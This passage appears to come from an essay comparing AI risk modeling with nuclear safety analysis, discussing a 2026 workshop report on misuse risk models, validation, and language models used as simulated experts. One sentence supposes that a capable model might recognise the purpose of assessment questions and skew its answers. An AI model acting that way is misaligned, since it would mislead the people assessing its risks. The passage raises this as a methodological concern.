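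*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models, mainly for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Many of the open problems would be familiar to a nuclear analyst. For example, most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. General Electric's 1966 estimate for reactors made a similar assumption about safety systems.

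The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models of each risk instead of one. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter. They add that models may agree on which safeguard works best even when their damage estimates differ greatly. The ammonia exercise supports this, since most teams agreed much more closely on the ranking of the dangers than on their frequencies. But a correct ranking is not enough to certify that a risk is below a limit. And agreement is reassuring only if the assumptions differ, which is hard to ensure when the same few language models help write them.

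Missing scenarios are also a concern because analysts can model only some of the ways people could misuse an AI system. Their total is therefore often a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider such totals useful for comparing safeguards but poorly suited to deciding whether a system is safe enough, which requires an upper bound. Certifying an action always requires an upper bound, so an omission that is tolerable in a societal risk model may make a certificate worthless.

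Validation is harder for the societal models than for many world models, because the catastrophes they model have not happened and records of near misses are poor. The developer of a world model for software, by contrast, could run thousands of complete trials. Much as nuclear analysts do, the workshop suggested checking how sensitive the result is to each input and testing parts of the model separately. For example, researchers can run a controlled trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's assumption. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model can pass internal checks and still be wrong about the world.

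The workshop also considered replacing some human experts with language models, because few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons, and expert elicitation is slow and expensive. Jackson and colleagues cite promising studies in which the simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. They also cite a study that found simulated experts biased towards subjects that are common in their training data, and novel catastrophes are not among those subjects. The method is also circular, because it uses AI systems to help assess systems of the same kind. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

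Jackson and colleagues recommend structured procedures and human oversight for simulated experts, as for human ones. A structured procedure can stop participants from copying each other, but not from having learned the same things. A panel of twenty simulated experts would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones if their errors were as closely correlated as those of the three forecasting models. Human seismologists who have worked together for 20 years are not fully independent either, but they did not all learn seismology from the same text.
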